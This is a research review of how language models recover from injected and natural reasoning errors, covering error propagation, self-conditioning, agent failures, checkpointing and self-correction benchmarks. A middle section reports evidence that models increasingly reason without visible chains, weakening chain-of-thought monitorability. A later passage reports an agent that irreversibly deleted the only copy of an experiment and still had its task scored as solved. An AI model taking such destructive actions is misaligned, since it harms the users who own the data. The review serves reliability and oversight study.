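Tests from late 2026 suggest that models recover from their own mistakes much less often than from injected ones. *SteadyThought* (2026) collected chains in which a model's first line of thought was wrong, then had the same model continue from there. Qwen3-8B reached the right answer 23.5% of the time, after an average of 9,830 more tokens, and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B did so 13.2% of the time, after an average of 7,838. The same 1.5B model had recovered from an early injected wrong step 81.6% of the time. Much of the gap must come from the difficulty of the problems, since a model's first thought is more likely to be wrong on a hard one.

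Recovery also depends on how far the model has continued after going wrong. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took Qwen3-4B's failed chains on competition problems, cut each at ten points, and sampled 16 continuations from each cut. In the chains shown in the paper, the model often succeeded from the early cuts, but its success rate dropped sharply at some point and stayed low. In such cases, going back to a point before the drop would work better than letting the model continue.

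*A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) reports that models were less likely to correct a wrong answer once it had stopped changing. The researchers repeatedly asked each model for its current answer as it reasoned. When a wrong answer matched all the recent ones, a Qwen3 model corrected it in 10.3% of short continuations, compared with 31.3% when fewer than half matched. For a DeepSeek model, the figures were 5.4% and 27.9%. A stable answer can still be wrong, and if it is, a little more reasoning will seldom change it.

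## Telling a real correction from a chain the model ignored

A recovery rate counts right answers, however the model reached them. A model that continues from 42 + 14 = 54 and still gives the correct answer, 28, may have repaired the false sum, redone the calculation without noticing the 54, or worked out the 28 inside the network before writing anything. In the last case, the chain had no effect on the answer. On a harder problem, a model that checks sums may catch a wrong one again, whereas a model that answered without using its chain will need the chain once the problem is too long to solve internally.

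### Propagation on easy and hard questions

Jia and Mu wanted to know when the written chain starts to matter. If Gemma-2-9B-IT's answer stayed right after they altered a step, that step had not determined it. If the answer followed the error, the chain was what they call load-bearing. They used grade-school mathematics, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning puzzles). The 21,238 continuations divided as follows:

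| Question set | Accuracy with no injected error | Silent bypass | Explicit correction | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Errors propagated more often as accuracy fell, which suggests that Gemma relied more on its chain on questions that were harder for it. On the grade-school problems, it nearly always reached the right answer without commenting on the error.

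The propagation rate for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. Two annotators read 35 of the continuations counted as propagation on that benchmark and found that 14 had the right answer, mostly because the scoring software had misread a stray letter "A" as the model's choice. If the same share of all propagation on BIG-Bench Hard (40%) is a scoring error, the true rate is about 25%, close to the rate on MMLU. In a small random sample, the annotators found propagation in 6 of 25 continuations on BIG-Bench Hard, 4 of 27 on MMLU and none of 8 on grade-school mathematics. The order is the same, but the sample is far too small to confirm a difference between the two harder sets.

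Comparing subjects within MMLU gives better evidence, because every question has four options and Jia and Mu used the same kinds of error throughout. In high-school psychology, where Gemma got 93% of the questions right, 7.5% of the errors propagated. In college mathematics, where it got 36% right, 52.2% propagated.

Lucky guesses may explain part of this range. A model that knows 15% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score about 36%, and nearly 60% of its right answers will be guesses. Jia and Mu kept questions that Gemma had answered correctly, so it may have guessed many of the college mathematics answers, and an injected error that changes a lucky guess hasn't broken any sound reasoning. In high-school psychology, by the same calculation, only 2–3% of the right answers would be guesses.

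### Difficulty and the kind of error

The comparison between question sets has another weakness. Jia and Mu had changed numbers and operators only in the grade-school problems, and had used false statements in words everywhere else. To separate the kind of error from difficulty, they added the missing combinations. They put false statements into grade-school problems, and changed numbers in the multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. The propagation rates were:

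| Injected error | Grade-school mathematics | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Numerical errors propagated about 16 times as often in the harder arithmetic. In a regression on 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of error accounted for 0.8%.

Those percentages understate how much the kind of error matters. In multistep arithmetic, numerical errors propagated 46 points more often than false statements, while the harder task raised the propagation of false statements by only 12 points. The hardest category in the regression contained only numerical errors, so the regression could not separate the effect of error type from that of task difficulty there.

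On other tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, numerical errors propagated less often than false statements. The rates were 18.9% for numerical errors and 22.6% for false statements on true/false expressions, and 16.2% and 24.2% on counting objects. A changed number matters little if the answer does not depend on it. Together, the results suggest that errors propagate most when the problem is hard for the model and the answer depends on what the error changed.

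The pattern also appeared in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets. Errors propagated 12.4% of the time on grade-school mathematics, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard. When the sentence injected into a grade-school problem falsely asserted that the answer was definitely a certain number, Llama wrote nothing more in 97.7% of the continuations. Jia and Mu counted these cases as propagation but left them out of their main results.

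A reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had much lower rates of 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%. Jia and Mu attribute this to reasoning training, which they think makes a model more likely to check its work. However, they altered only the solution that the model wrote after it had finished thinking, when it could probably take the correct values from its earlier reasoning. The model also solved only 38.5% of the grade-school problems in their setup, compared with about 85% in published tests. The low rates are therefore weak evidence about how it handles an error in the middle of its reasoning.

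### How the judge's instructions change the result

Jia and Mu used another model, Claude Haiku, to sort the recoveries that simple rules could not classify. They then had a model relabel all 15,336 recoveries under four versions of the instructions. The share labeled silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, although the continuations were the same each time.

The main difficulty is classifying a continuation that uses the right value without mentioning the wrong one. By Jia and Mu's definition, this is a silent bypass, but they originally instructed the judge to count it as a correction.

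The propagation rate was the same under all four versions only because the researchers did not relabel the wrong answers. Human labels are better evidence that propagation is easy to identify. Two annotators independently labelled 500 continuations and agreed on every case of propagation. Their propagation labels matched the original ones 96.2% of the time, and most mismatches came from the scoring errors on BIG-Bench Hard.

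The annotators judged 86 of the 119 continuations originally labelled as explicit corrections to be silent bypasses. The sample overrepresented disputed cases, so the share in the full data is probably lower, but the correction rates in the first table are almost certainly too high. Labels from the version of the judge's instructions that produced the fewest corrections matched the annotators' labels 84% of the time, compared with 63% for the original version. A tester should therefore count a correction only when the continuation refers to the error, and should publish the judge's instructions with the results.

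### Wrong reasoning followed by a right answer

Reasoning models have a second chance to recover from an error when they write a visible answer after thinking. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* examined this stage by prefilling each model's reasoning with a natural-sounding opening, written by GPT-5, that contained an arithmetic error.

In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The injected opening gave 3 + 4 = 6. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B used the 6, found ten eggs were left, and ended its thinking with a total of $20. In its visible answer, it wrote 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct $18, without mentioning the $20.

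Three R1-Distill models often gave the right visible answer without correcting the error in their thinking. They did this on 55–78% of grade-school problems and 41–58% of competition mathematics problems. They corrected the error during their thinking on fewer than 6% of the grade-school problems. Qwen3-4B did so more often, on 42.7% of the grade-school problems and 81.9% of the competition problems. On another 20.1% of the grade-school problems, it was right only in the visible answer.

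The researchers call this hidden self-correction and attribute it to an internal mechanism that detects the error but leaves no trace in the output. A simpler explanation is that the model solves the easy problem again when it writes the answer. It would then get 7 by adding 3 and 4, whether or not it had detected that the 6 was wrong.

To test other explanations, the researchers changed the conditions in several ways. The table shows how often wrong thinking was followed by a right answer on the grade-school problems:

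| Condition | R1-Distill 8B | R1-Distill 14B | R1-Distill 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 55.1% | 77.4% | 74.0% |
| Thinking ended right after the error | 67.3% | 77.6% | 80.1% |
| Question hidden while the model wrote its answer | 41.4% | 62.0% | 66.8% |
| Answer had to start with "Based on my thinking above" | 31.6% | 55.3% | 62.6% |

The three models still recovered 69–72% of the time on new versions of the problems that GPT-5 wrote with different numbers and settings, so they had not simply memorised the answers.

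The researchers hid the question to test whether the models were ignoring their reasoning and solving the problem again. But in the egg example, the reasoning still contained the 16 eggs, the three for breakfast, the four for baking and the $2 price, so the model could still redo every calculation with the question hidden.

The other conditions also fit the simpler explanation. Recovery was at least as common when the thinking ended right after the error, so the models did not need further reasoning to overcome it. When the answer had to refer back to the thinking, recovery fell by 11 to 24 points, as expected if the models otherwise tended to start afresh. No condition left the thinking empty. Such a condition would have shown how many problems the models could solve in the visible answer alone, and so how much recovery to expect without error detection.

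### The critique vector

The researchers also looked for the mechanism inside the models. They took 1,000 problems and ran each one twice, once with correct thinking and once with corrupted thinking, in cases where both runs ended in the right answer. For each run, they averaged the model's activations, which are the numbers a layer of the network produces, over all the tokens of the visible answer. Subtracting one average from the other and averaging over the problems gives what they call the critique vector:

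v = average of (h_corrupted − h_correct).

In later runs, they added a multiple of this vector to the activations (h + αv). A positive α should make the model more critical, and a negative α less critical. The words most closely associated with the vector included "Nope" and "wrongly" in Qwen3-4B and "Wait" and "however" in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

The vector did affect how well the models found errors. With α = 1, the share of mistakes they located in written math solutions rose by about 5 percentage points. After an injected error, Qwen3-4B reached the right answer 77% of the time without the vector, nearly 90% with α = 1 and slightly over 50% with α = −1. Adding the model's representation of the word "wrong" instead had no consistent effect. The gains were small on problems without injected errors. On the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem competition, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B improved from 63.3% to 66.7%,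 a difference of one problem.

These results suggest that the vector is related to checking, but they are weaker evidence that it produced the right answer to the egg problem. The vector comes from comparing answers that contradict the earlier thinking with answers that repeat it, so it may partly represent the contradiction rather than checking.

The researchers also tested whether they were only detecting corrupted text. They trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of run, then applied it to runs with corrupted thinking that ended in a wrong answer. It labelled 64–68% of these as recoveries, compared with over 98% of the real recoveries. The classifier was therefore responding to more than the corruption. But it used activations from the visible answer, where a recovering model has already written the correct sum. Activations from just before the answer begins would better indicate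 whether the model had already detected the error.

Jia and Mu had less success with a similar method. They could predict with 75% accuracy from Gemma's activations whether a continuation would show bypass, correction or propagation, but pushing the activations in the corresponding direction rarely changed the outcome. Their strongest intervention changed only 14 of 57 cases of propagation and almost no bypasses. The two studies used different models and built their vectors differently, so the results do not directly conflict.

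### Natural errors are much harder to repair

Hidden recovery, in which wrong thinking is followed by a right answer, almost disappeared without injected errors. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism* reports it on at most 1.9% of grade-school problems and 0.4% of competition problems.

Those are percentages of all problems, however, and on most of them the thinking contained no error to repair. A fairer comparison uses only the cases in which the thinking ended with a wrong result. These can be calculated from the paper's figures for grade-school mathematics:

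| Model | Thinking ended wrong | Right answer in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.1% of problems | 5% |
| R1-Distill 8B | 17.5% | 11% |
| R1-Distill 14B | 7.3% | 7% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 5.5% | 9% |

In their visible answers, the R1-Distill models recovered from about 7–11% of their own errors, compared with at least 55–78% of the injected ones. The gap is smaller than the published percentages suggest, but still large. These figures exclude errors that a model made and fixed before it finished thinking, so they do not measure correction during reasoning.

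The researchers conclude that the models do not use their critique ability on natural errors. But the same gap between injected and natural errors could appear if natural errors fall mostly on harder problems. Suppose a model never detects errors and starts again after each one. It has a 99.9% chance of solving each of 95% of the problems, and a 5% chance of solving each of the rest. If a tester injects an error into every problem, the model will still get 95% of the problems right. If the model makes its own errors, 98% of them will be on the hard problems, and starting again will succeed only 7% of the time.

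A second attempt may also fail because the model makes the same mistake again. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) used models' uncertainty about each token to predict which chains would end in a wrong answer. In a pattern they call committed failure, the opening of the chain predicted failure better than the whole chain did. They interpret this as the model settling on a wrong approach early, after which it may repeat the same wrong answer in new attempts. They did not measure repair, so this is only indirect evidence about recovery rates.

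High recovery from injected errors is therefore poor evidence that a model catches its own mistakes. It is better evidence that the model will recover from outside errors, such as a wrong value from a tool, because the model may be able to do the step correctly itself. Even then, the test problems have to be about as hard as the model's real tasks.

To study natural errors, a tester could use problems that the model solves about half the time. For each problem, the tester would find the first wrong step in a failed attempt and let the model continue from there several times, then insert the same wrong step at a matching point in a successful attempt and do the same. Because the problem and the error would be identical in both cases, any difference in recovery would have to come from the surrounding reasoning. If recovery were low in both, the problem's difficulty would be the more likely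 cause.

### Models that need less written reasoning

The better a model is at solving problems without a chain of thought, the less its recovery from an injected error shows that it corrected the error rather than ignored the chain. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that frontier models were getting better at this. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit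 for the models the institute had tested before was about 6 minutes.

Other researchers have measured the same ability over a wider range of tasks. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes 43 benchmarks on which models had to answer without a chain of thought. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* applied 37 of these benchmarks to Astra. Without a chain, Astra got 97% of a set of grade-school problems right, compared with 84% for GPT-5.5. On competition mathematics, Astra scored 77% and GPT-5.5 scored 39%.

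Many of the experiments described so far used grade-school mathematics, which was already easy for the small models of 2025. With frontier models, these problems can no longer be used to tell whether a model corrected an injected error or ignored the written chain. Astra, for example, can solve 97% of them without written reasoning, so if it recovered from an injected error on 97%, that would be almost no evidence that it can repair errors.

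This limitation is likely to grow. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, found that better pretraining (the first stage of training, on large amounts of text) and some changes to a model's architecture improve reasoning without a chain.

Being able to solve a problem without a chain does not mean that a model ignores the chain when it has one. A model may follow a written error on a problem that it could have solved in its head. Testers can check for this by also running each problem with no chain. For problems that the model reliably solves from the intact chain, the results can be read as follows:

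| Answer with no chain | Answer after the injected error | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model may have repaired the error or never needed the chain |
| Right | Wrong | The model followed the error although it did not need the chain |
| Wrong | Right | The model repaired the error or redid the work in writing |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model needed the chain, and the error spread |

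The test without a chain should include meaningless text about as long as the chain, because extra tokens can help a model even when they contain no reasoning. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 points. Without this control, a tester could mistake the benefit of extra tokens for a correction of the error.

An injection test is most informative on problems that the model reliably solves with a chain and usually fails without one. Astra scored only 31% on sudoku and 15% on KenKen, a similar number puzzle, when it could not write out its reasoning. If it reliably solves such puzzles with a chain, they would make a much better injection test than grade-school mathematics.

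## Errors that persist and multiply in long runs

Most injection tests end after one answer, but an agent may work for hundreds of turns with its earlier answers still in the context. An early mistake can persist, as when a wrong total carries over into every later total. It can also multiply, because models tend to continue the pattern of earlier answers. Developers rely on this tendency when they put worked examples in a prompt, but if the examples are the model's own wrong answers, continuing the pattern means making more mistakes. This rise in a model's error rate when its context contains its own earlier errors is called self-conditioning.

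### Separating past errors from length

Sinha and colleagues measured self-conditioning with their running-total task. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn names one word, and the model must look up its number, add it to the total and reply with only the new total. If "alarm" is 25 and "coach" is −31, the total goes from 0 to 25 and then to −6. Models were almost perfect at lookups alone and at additions alone. When they had to add given numbers to a running total, their accuracy slowly fell. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in keeping track of the total.

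A turn counts as right if the model adds the correct number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. A single mistake then makes only one turn wrong, so falling accuracy per turn means the model is making new mistakes.

Accuracy could also fall because the context gets longer. To separate this effect from self-conditioning, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 99% at turn 1, 90% at turn 100 after a fully correct history, and 70% at turn 100 after a history full of errors. Length then accounts for a loss of 9 points and self-conditioning for another 20.

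Both effects appeared. Larger models lost less accuracy as runs got longer, and three very large ones (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at continuing patterns in their context, including patterns of mistakes.

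Qwen3 models with thinking enabled showed no self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong.

### Why thinking helped

Sinha and colleagues give two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce a correct answer instead of the most likely continuation. Or the benefit may come from the software, which deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each new turn independently.

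Some of the evidence favours the second explanation. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, and deleting old turns also reduced self-conditioning in Gemma 3 12B, which ran without thinking. Gemma 3 models that were prompted to reason step by step, with the reasoning from all earlier turns kept in the context, still self-conditioned.

That comparison does not settle the question, because the Gemma models differed from the thinking Qwen3 models in both their training and the text left in their context. A cleaner test would leave the old reasoning in a thinking model's context. If self-conditioning returned, that would show that deleting the reasoning had prevented it. The researchers report no such test. They tried deleting old reasoning from the Gemma models' context, but the models then stopped reasoning altogether.

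The paper also ranked models by how many additions they could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, but these are 2025 models, so the ranking is now only of historical interest. More recently, *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) showed that a model can keep exact track of its state over a long series of dependent steps. The model carried the state of an MD5 checksum, in which a single wrong bit ruins the result, through 196 dependent tool calls, though it needed repeated sampling of the basic operations to do so reliably.

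### A counter that stays wrong

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) studies errors that persist by giving Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, a ledger of 400 records. Each message contains a code, two whole numbers and a random string. The model must reply with the number of records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the string. If the code has appeared before, it must report a duplicate instead. Its replies stay in the context.

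Serval ran the task 20 times on each of two machines. The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps on either machine. But the error rate for duplicates rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. By then, some codes repeated ones from 150 or 300 steps earlier, and the model also began to report new codes as duplicates.

At about step 100, Serval then raised the counter by 10 in one of the model's replies. In 20 of 20 runs, the count was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. If the model had even a 1% chance of correcting the count at each step, all 20 runs would have stayed wrong for 16 steps only about 4% of the time. In another 20 runs, Serval put the true value before each later message, and the counter was right again within two steps every time.

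A harder test placed a block of irrelevant text before every message for 200 steps:

| Added to the irrelevant text | Runs with a counter error | Replies with a wrong counter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| A neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 of 20 | 43% |
| The true value, once, after the first error | 15 of 20 | 21% |
| The true value, before every message | 0 of 20 | 0% |

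A single reminder did not reliably correct the counter. Of the 15 runs that received one, four stayed correct until the end, four recovered but later failed again, and five never recovered. The other two recovered only briefly or ended too soon to tell. Dozens of wrong counts may remain in the context after a single reminder, and the model can go back to following them.

Testing one small model can show that a wrong value can survive many steps even when each step is trivial, but not how common this failure is. The 95% interval for 20 out of 20 starts at 83%, but it applies only to Qwen3-8B on this task. The instructions told the model to carry the previous count forward, so adding 1 to the last number was a reasonable way to follow them. A model that thinks before replying might notice the jump, but Serval did not test one. The result may not carry over to harder kinds of state, because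 the running total in Sinha and colleagues' task decayed even without tampering, while this counter did not.

### Conversations that do not recover

In a conversation, an early guess can have the same effect as the altered counter. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into pieces that a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. In one conversation, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses two every 15 minutes to melting.

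All 15 models did worse when the instruction was split across several messages than when they received it all at once, by 39% on average. Listing all the pieces in a single message preserved 95% of the original performance, so the splitting lost little information. The models often guessed at missing details, proposed a full solution too early and then relied on it. Scores in the best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between the best and worst runs on the same task more than doubled.

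The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did about as badly as the rest. Thinking had prevented self-conditioning in the running-total task, but that task required no guessing. Here the model commits to an assumption in its visible answer, which stays in the conversation.

Repeating the user's information helped only partly. On four of the six tasks, GPT-4o scored 93% with the full instruction and 59% when it arrived in pieces. Restating everything in one final message raised the 59% to 77%, and restating it at every turn raised it to 65%. These reminders repeated the question, but the model's wrong solutions stayed in the context, not marked as wrong. Serval's reminder, by contrast, gave the correct value of what had gone wrong.

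Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested how much a model's own replies contribute. They replayed similar conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged". On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes but 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, so the success rate rose from 69% to 75%. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because rerunning the same edit did not always give the same result. Scores rose on function calls but fell on programming, where later work may build on earlier code.

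### What happens in long agent runs

Studies of agents in 2026 found that mistakes cluster. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,518 runs by models from the Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and other families. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

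Self-conditioning could produce this pattern, but so could a difficult part of a task or a bad plan that spoils several steps in a row. The figures are also weak evidence about repair, because a correct step can follow a wrong one without undoing the damage. In 84.1% of the failed runs, the last step was correct when judged by itself.

Clear feedback from the environment greatly helped agents recover from their mistakes. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Computer-use agents noticed their mistakes more often but, without clear feedback, seldom fixed them and solved only 19% of the tasks.

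Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, tested recovery more directly. They took failed runs on long desktop tasks, found the decisive mistake in each, and restored the computer to its state at several points after it. The same agent then carried on from there:

| Steps since the mistake | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.9% | 29.4% | 16.9% |
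| 10 | 21.4% | 21.7% | 10.3% |
| 20 | 0% | 18.2% | 6.3% |
| 25 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each agent had already failed these tasks, so the rates are lower than they would be on typical tasks. GPT-5.5 normally solved 85% of the full set.

The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, so 25 steps after the original mistake they could no longer see the screenshot from it. Hu and colleagues link the fall in recovery rates to zero at that distance to this loss. The published percentages imply that Claude had only 7 cases at 25 steps and Kimi-K3 only 10. If their recovery rates had stayed the same as at 20 steps, there would still have been about a one in eight chance of both scoring zero. Including a weaker agent, EvoCUA-32B, lowers the chance of all three scoring zero to about 3%. The drop is probably real, but its size in strong models is uncertain.

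When the mistake was in a different application from the one on screen, agents (including three weaker ones) never went back to it in 67% of cases. They corrected the visible result but not its source. One agent invented subscription charges at step 14, and 50 steps later the charges were in both a saved memo and a draft post. Editing the post would not have fixed the memo or recovered the real charges.

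### Keeping state outside the chain and restating it

A program can store important values in a file or database so that the model does not have to carry them from one reply to the next. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes a robot whose software stores an obstacle's position outside the conversation and checks each planned route against it. The constraint then still applies after hundreds of steps, when the original instruction is tens of thousands of tokens back.

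The main drawback is that someone has to decide in advance what to store and write the code that updates it. This is easy for a counter, a price or a list of completed files, but harder for a plan or an interpretation of what the user wants.

Restating a stored value takes few tokens. Serval's reminder added about 16 to a prompt of more than 6,600. Serval tested only two frequencies, a single reminder and a reminder before every message, so the best frequency is unknown.

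But adding more text can cause new errors. In another of Serval's tests, a list of all the codes seen so far reduced errors on duplicates, but the counter then failed in all 20 runs. A developer should restate only what the next step needs and check that other parts of the task still work.

The stored state can also be wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs and found that agents kept and reused a faulty state in 74 of them. In 71, the first error was in the agent's knowledge of the task, such as a plan, a fact sheet or a belief about what a page contained. A reminder drawn from a faulty fact sheet would repeat the error before every message.

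Serval's reminders worked because the test software had the true count. In practice, the value should come from a source the model can't alter by mistake, unlike a summary it writes itself. For example, a program can count the messages or read the price from the original database each time.

### Dropping old text

Removing old text also removes the bad examples in it. Gemma 3 12B kept its running total correct for longer as Sinha and colleagues reduced the number of past turns it could see. This works because the task needs only the latest total and the next number. Removing old turns reduces new mistakes but does not repair a total that is already wrong.

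Ordinary conversations also contain much that later turns don't need. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of shortening real chats for four models, including GPT-5.2. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, or keeping only the latest exchange, often matched the quality of the full history with about an eighth of the text. Deleting the whole history, including the user's messages, clearly lowered quality. In one chat, a model had written code for UMAP, a data-plotting method, and the user then asked for another method, t-SNE. The model copied a setting from its old reply that didn't belong in the new code, which introduced a bug. It wrote correct code when the old reply was removed from the context.

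Trimming fails when the removed text contains the evidence needed for a repair. In the desktop tasks, a mistake had often changed a file, and deleting the old screenshot removed the agent's record of the cause without restoring the file. Before removing old steps from the context, the system should therefore save a searchable log of what the agent read and changed.

Telling a model to start afresh is a poor substitute for removing false text. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) pressured models to accept wrong answers, then gave them an ordinary reset instruction. Mistral-7B still missed 80.4% of the questions it answered correctly in a clean context.

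The most extreme form of trimming gives the model only the current state and asks for one step. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested this on a puzzle in which two rows of checkers must swap places. This method usually worked better than one long answer, but errors became permanent because the next call had no history to compare the state with. Models also got a few hard positions wrong more than half the time. With o4-mini, the method failed on puzzles longer than 143 moves.

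Pushkin and Abbé's remedy restores a little context. When several attempts at a move disagree, the model works out eight moves ahead from the current position and the one before it, which can expose a bad move. With this change, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles that needed 195 moves. The extra calls add computation only on the hard moves.

### Restarting from a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved state from which a run can restart. Suppose a task has 500 steps, each with a 1% chance of error, and the model never repairs a mistake. A full run succeeds 0.99^500 = 0.66% of the time, so repeating it until it succeeds would take about 152 attempts on average, or 76,000 steps. If the system instead checks the work every 50 steps and returns to the last checkpoint when a segment fails, each segment succeeds 0.99^50 = 60.5% of the time and takes 1.65 attempts on average. The whole task then takes about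 830 steps.

This calculation assumes that the check finds every error. If it misses one bad segment in ten, about 6% of the segments it accepts are wrong, and only 53% of the finished runs are correct. If a checkpoint is saved after an undetected error, every restart from it begins with that error. The calculation also assumes that a new attempt has a fresh chance of success. If a segment contains a step that the model almost always gets wrong, as in the checkers puzzle, restarting mostly repeats the failure.

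It can also be hard to tell how far back to restart. In the runs that Hu and colleagues studied, mistakes went unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and 60% were noticed only at the last step. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a run, and even the best found it in fewer than a third of cases. A system should therefore keep several checkpoints, not just the latest, and go back further if the first restart fails.

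Finally, the checkpoint has to include everything the agent can change. Restoring the conversation does not restore a deleted file or recall a sent email. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, 75% of them irreversible. One agent that had run out of disk space deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the benchmark still scored its task as solved. The system can snapshot files and databases before each risky action, though this takes storage and time. It has to check actions it can't roll back, such as payments and emails, before taking them.

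## Getting a model to correct its own errors

Reminders and checkpoints depend on software around the model, so it would be simpler if the model fixed its own mistakes. If it leaves a mistake in place because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, only a more capable model will help. If it has the knowledge but fails to use it, a prompt or some extra training may be enough.

### The same error in two places

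*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn. In one example, the question was 1 + 1. When "The answer is 3" was already in the model's own turn, the model stopped without correcting it. When the 3 was in the user's message, the model replied that the answer was 2, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the first failure.

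Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's turn) / (success rate with the error in the user's message).

The blind spot is the relative drop in how often a model reaches the right final answer when an error is in its own turn instead of being presented by the user. For example, a model that succeeds 80% of the time when the user presents the error and 28.4% when the error is in its own turn has a blind spot of 1 − 0.284/0.8 = 64.5%. The average blind spot for 14 open models without reasoning training was also 64.5%.

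The questions came in three sets: 286 trivial ones, 1,313 grade-school problems with errors written by GPT-4.1, and 448 harder problems with errors from real model output. The average success rates were:

| Condition | Trivial | Grade-school | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Error in the model's turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Error in the model's turn, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
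| Error in the model's turn, then "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |

Recovery rates varied widely between models. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B with thinking off recovered from 0.4%.

The two conditions differ in more than who appears to have written the error. When the error is in the user's message, the model has a new turn to solve the problem from scratch, whereas an error in its own turn can look like a finished answer. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate these effects.

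In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the effect of a new chance to answer from the effect of where the wrong claim appears. They left a wrong claim in the model's earlier reasoning and asked the model to audit its work in every condition, so it always had a new chance to answer. In some conditions they also repeated the claim, word for word, as a user message, a tool result or an entry in the system's memory. This raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. When the claim was repeated as a memory entry, Llama-3.3-70B's correction rate on 30 mathematics problems rose from 0% to 87%.

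But the labels did not improve the final answers, because the models had often reached the right answer without mentioning the error. A request to check may therefore be enough to get many right answers, while the label mostly affects whether the model mentions the error. In one model, part of the increase came from singling out the claim with brackets or tags that named no source. In a working system, the claim to single out would not be known.

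The results for natural errors are less hopeful. Tsui collected mistakes that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. The blind-spot formula doesn't apply because the success rate in the model's own turn is zero by definition. Tsui treats these percentages as the minimum share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch, though some of the corrections could be lucky second attempts. The other 90% or so may include many errors that the models could not have corrected under any label, so the 64.5% can't be used to estimate how many natural errors a better prompt would fix.

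### Adding "Wait"

The simplest remedy is to append "Wait" to the model's text and let it continue. This reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. It raised DeepSeek-V3 from 57% to 90% across the three sets, about the same as the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning models gain less from it because they already recover from most such errors.

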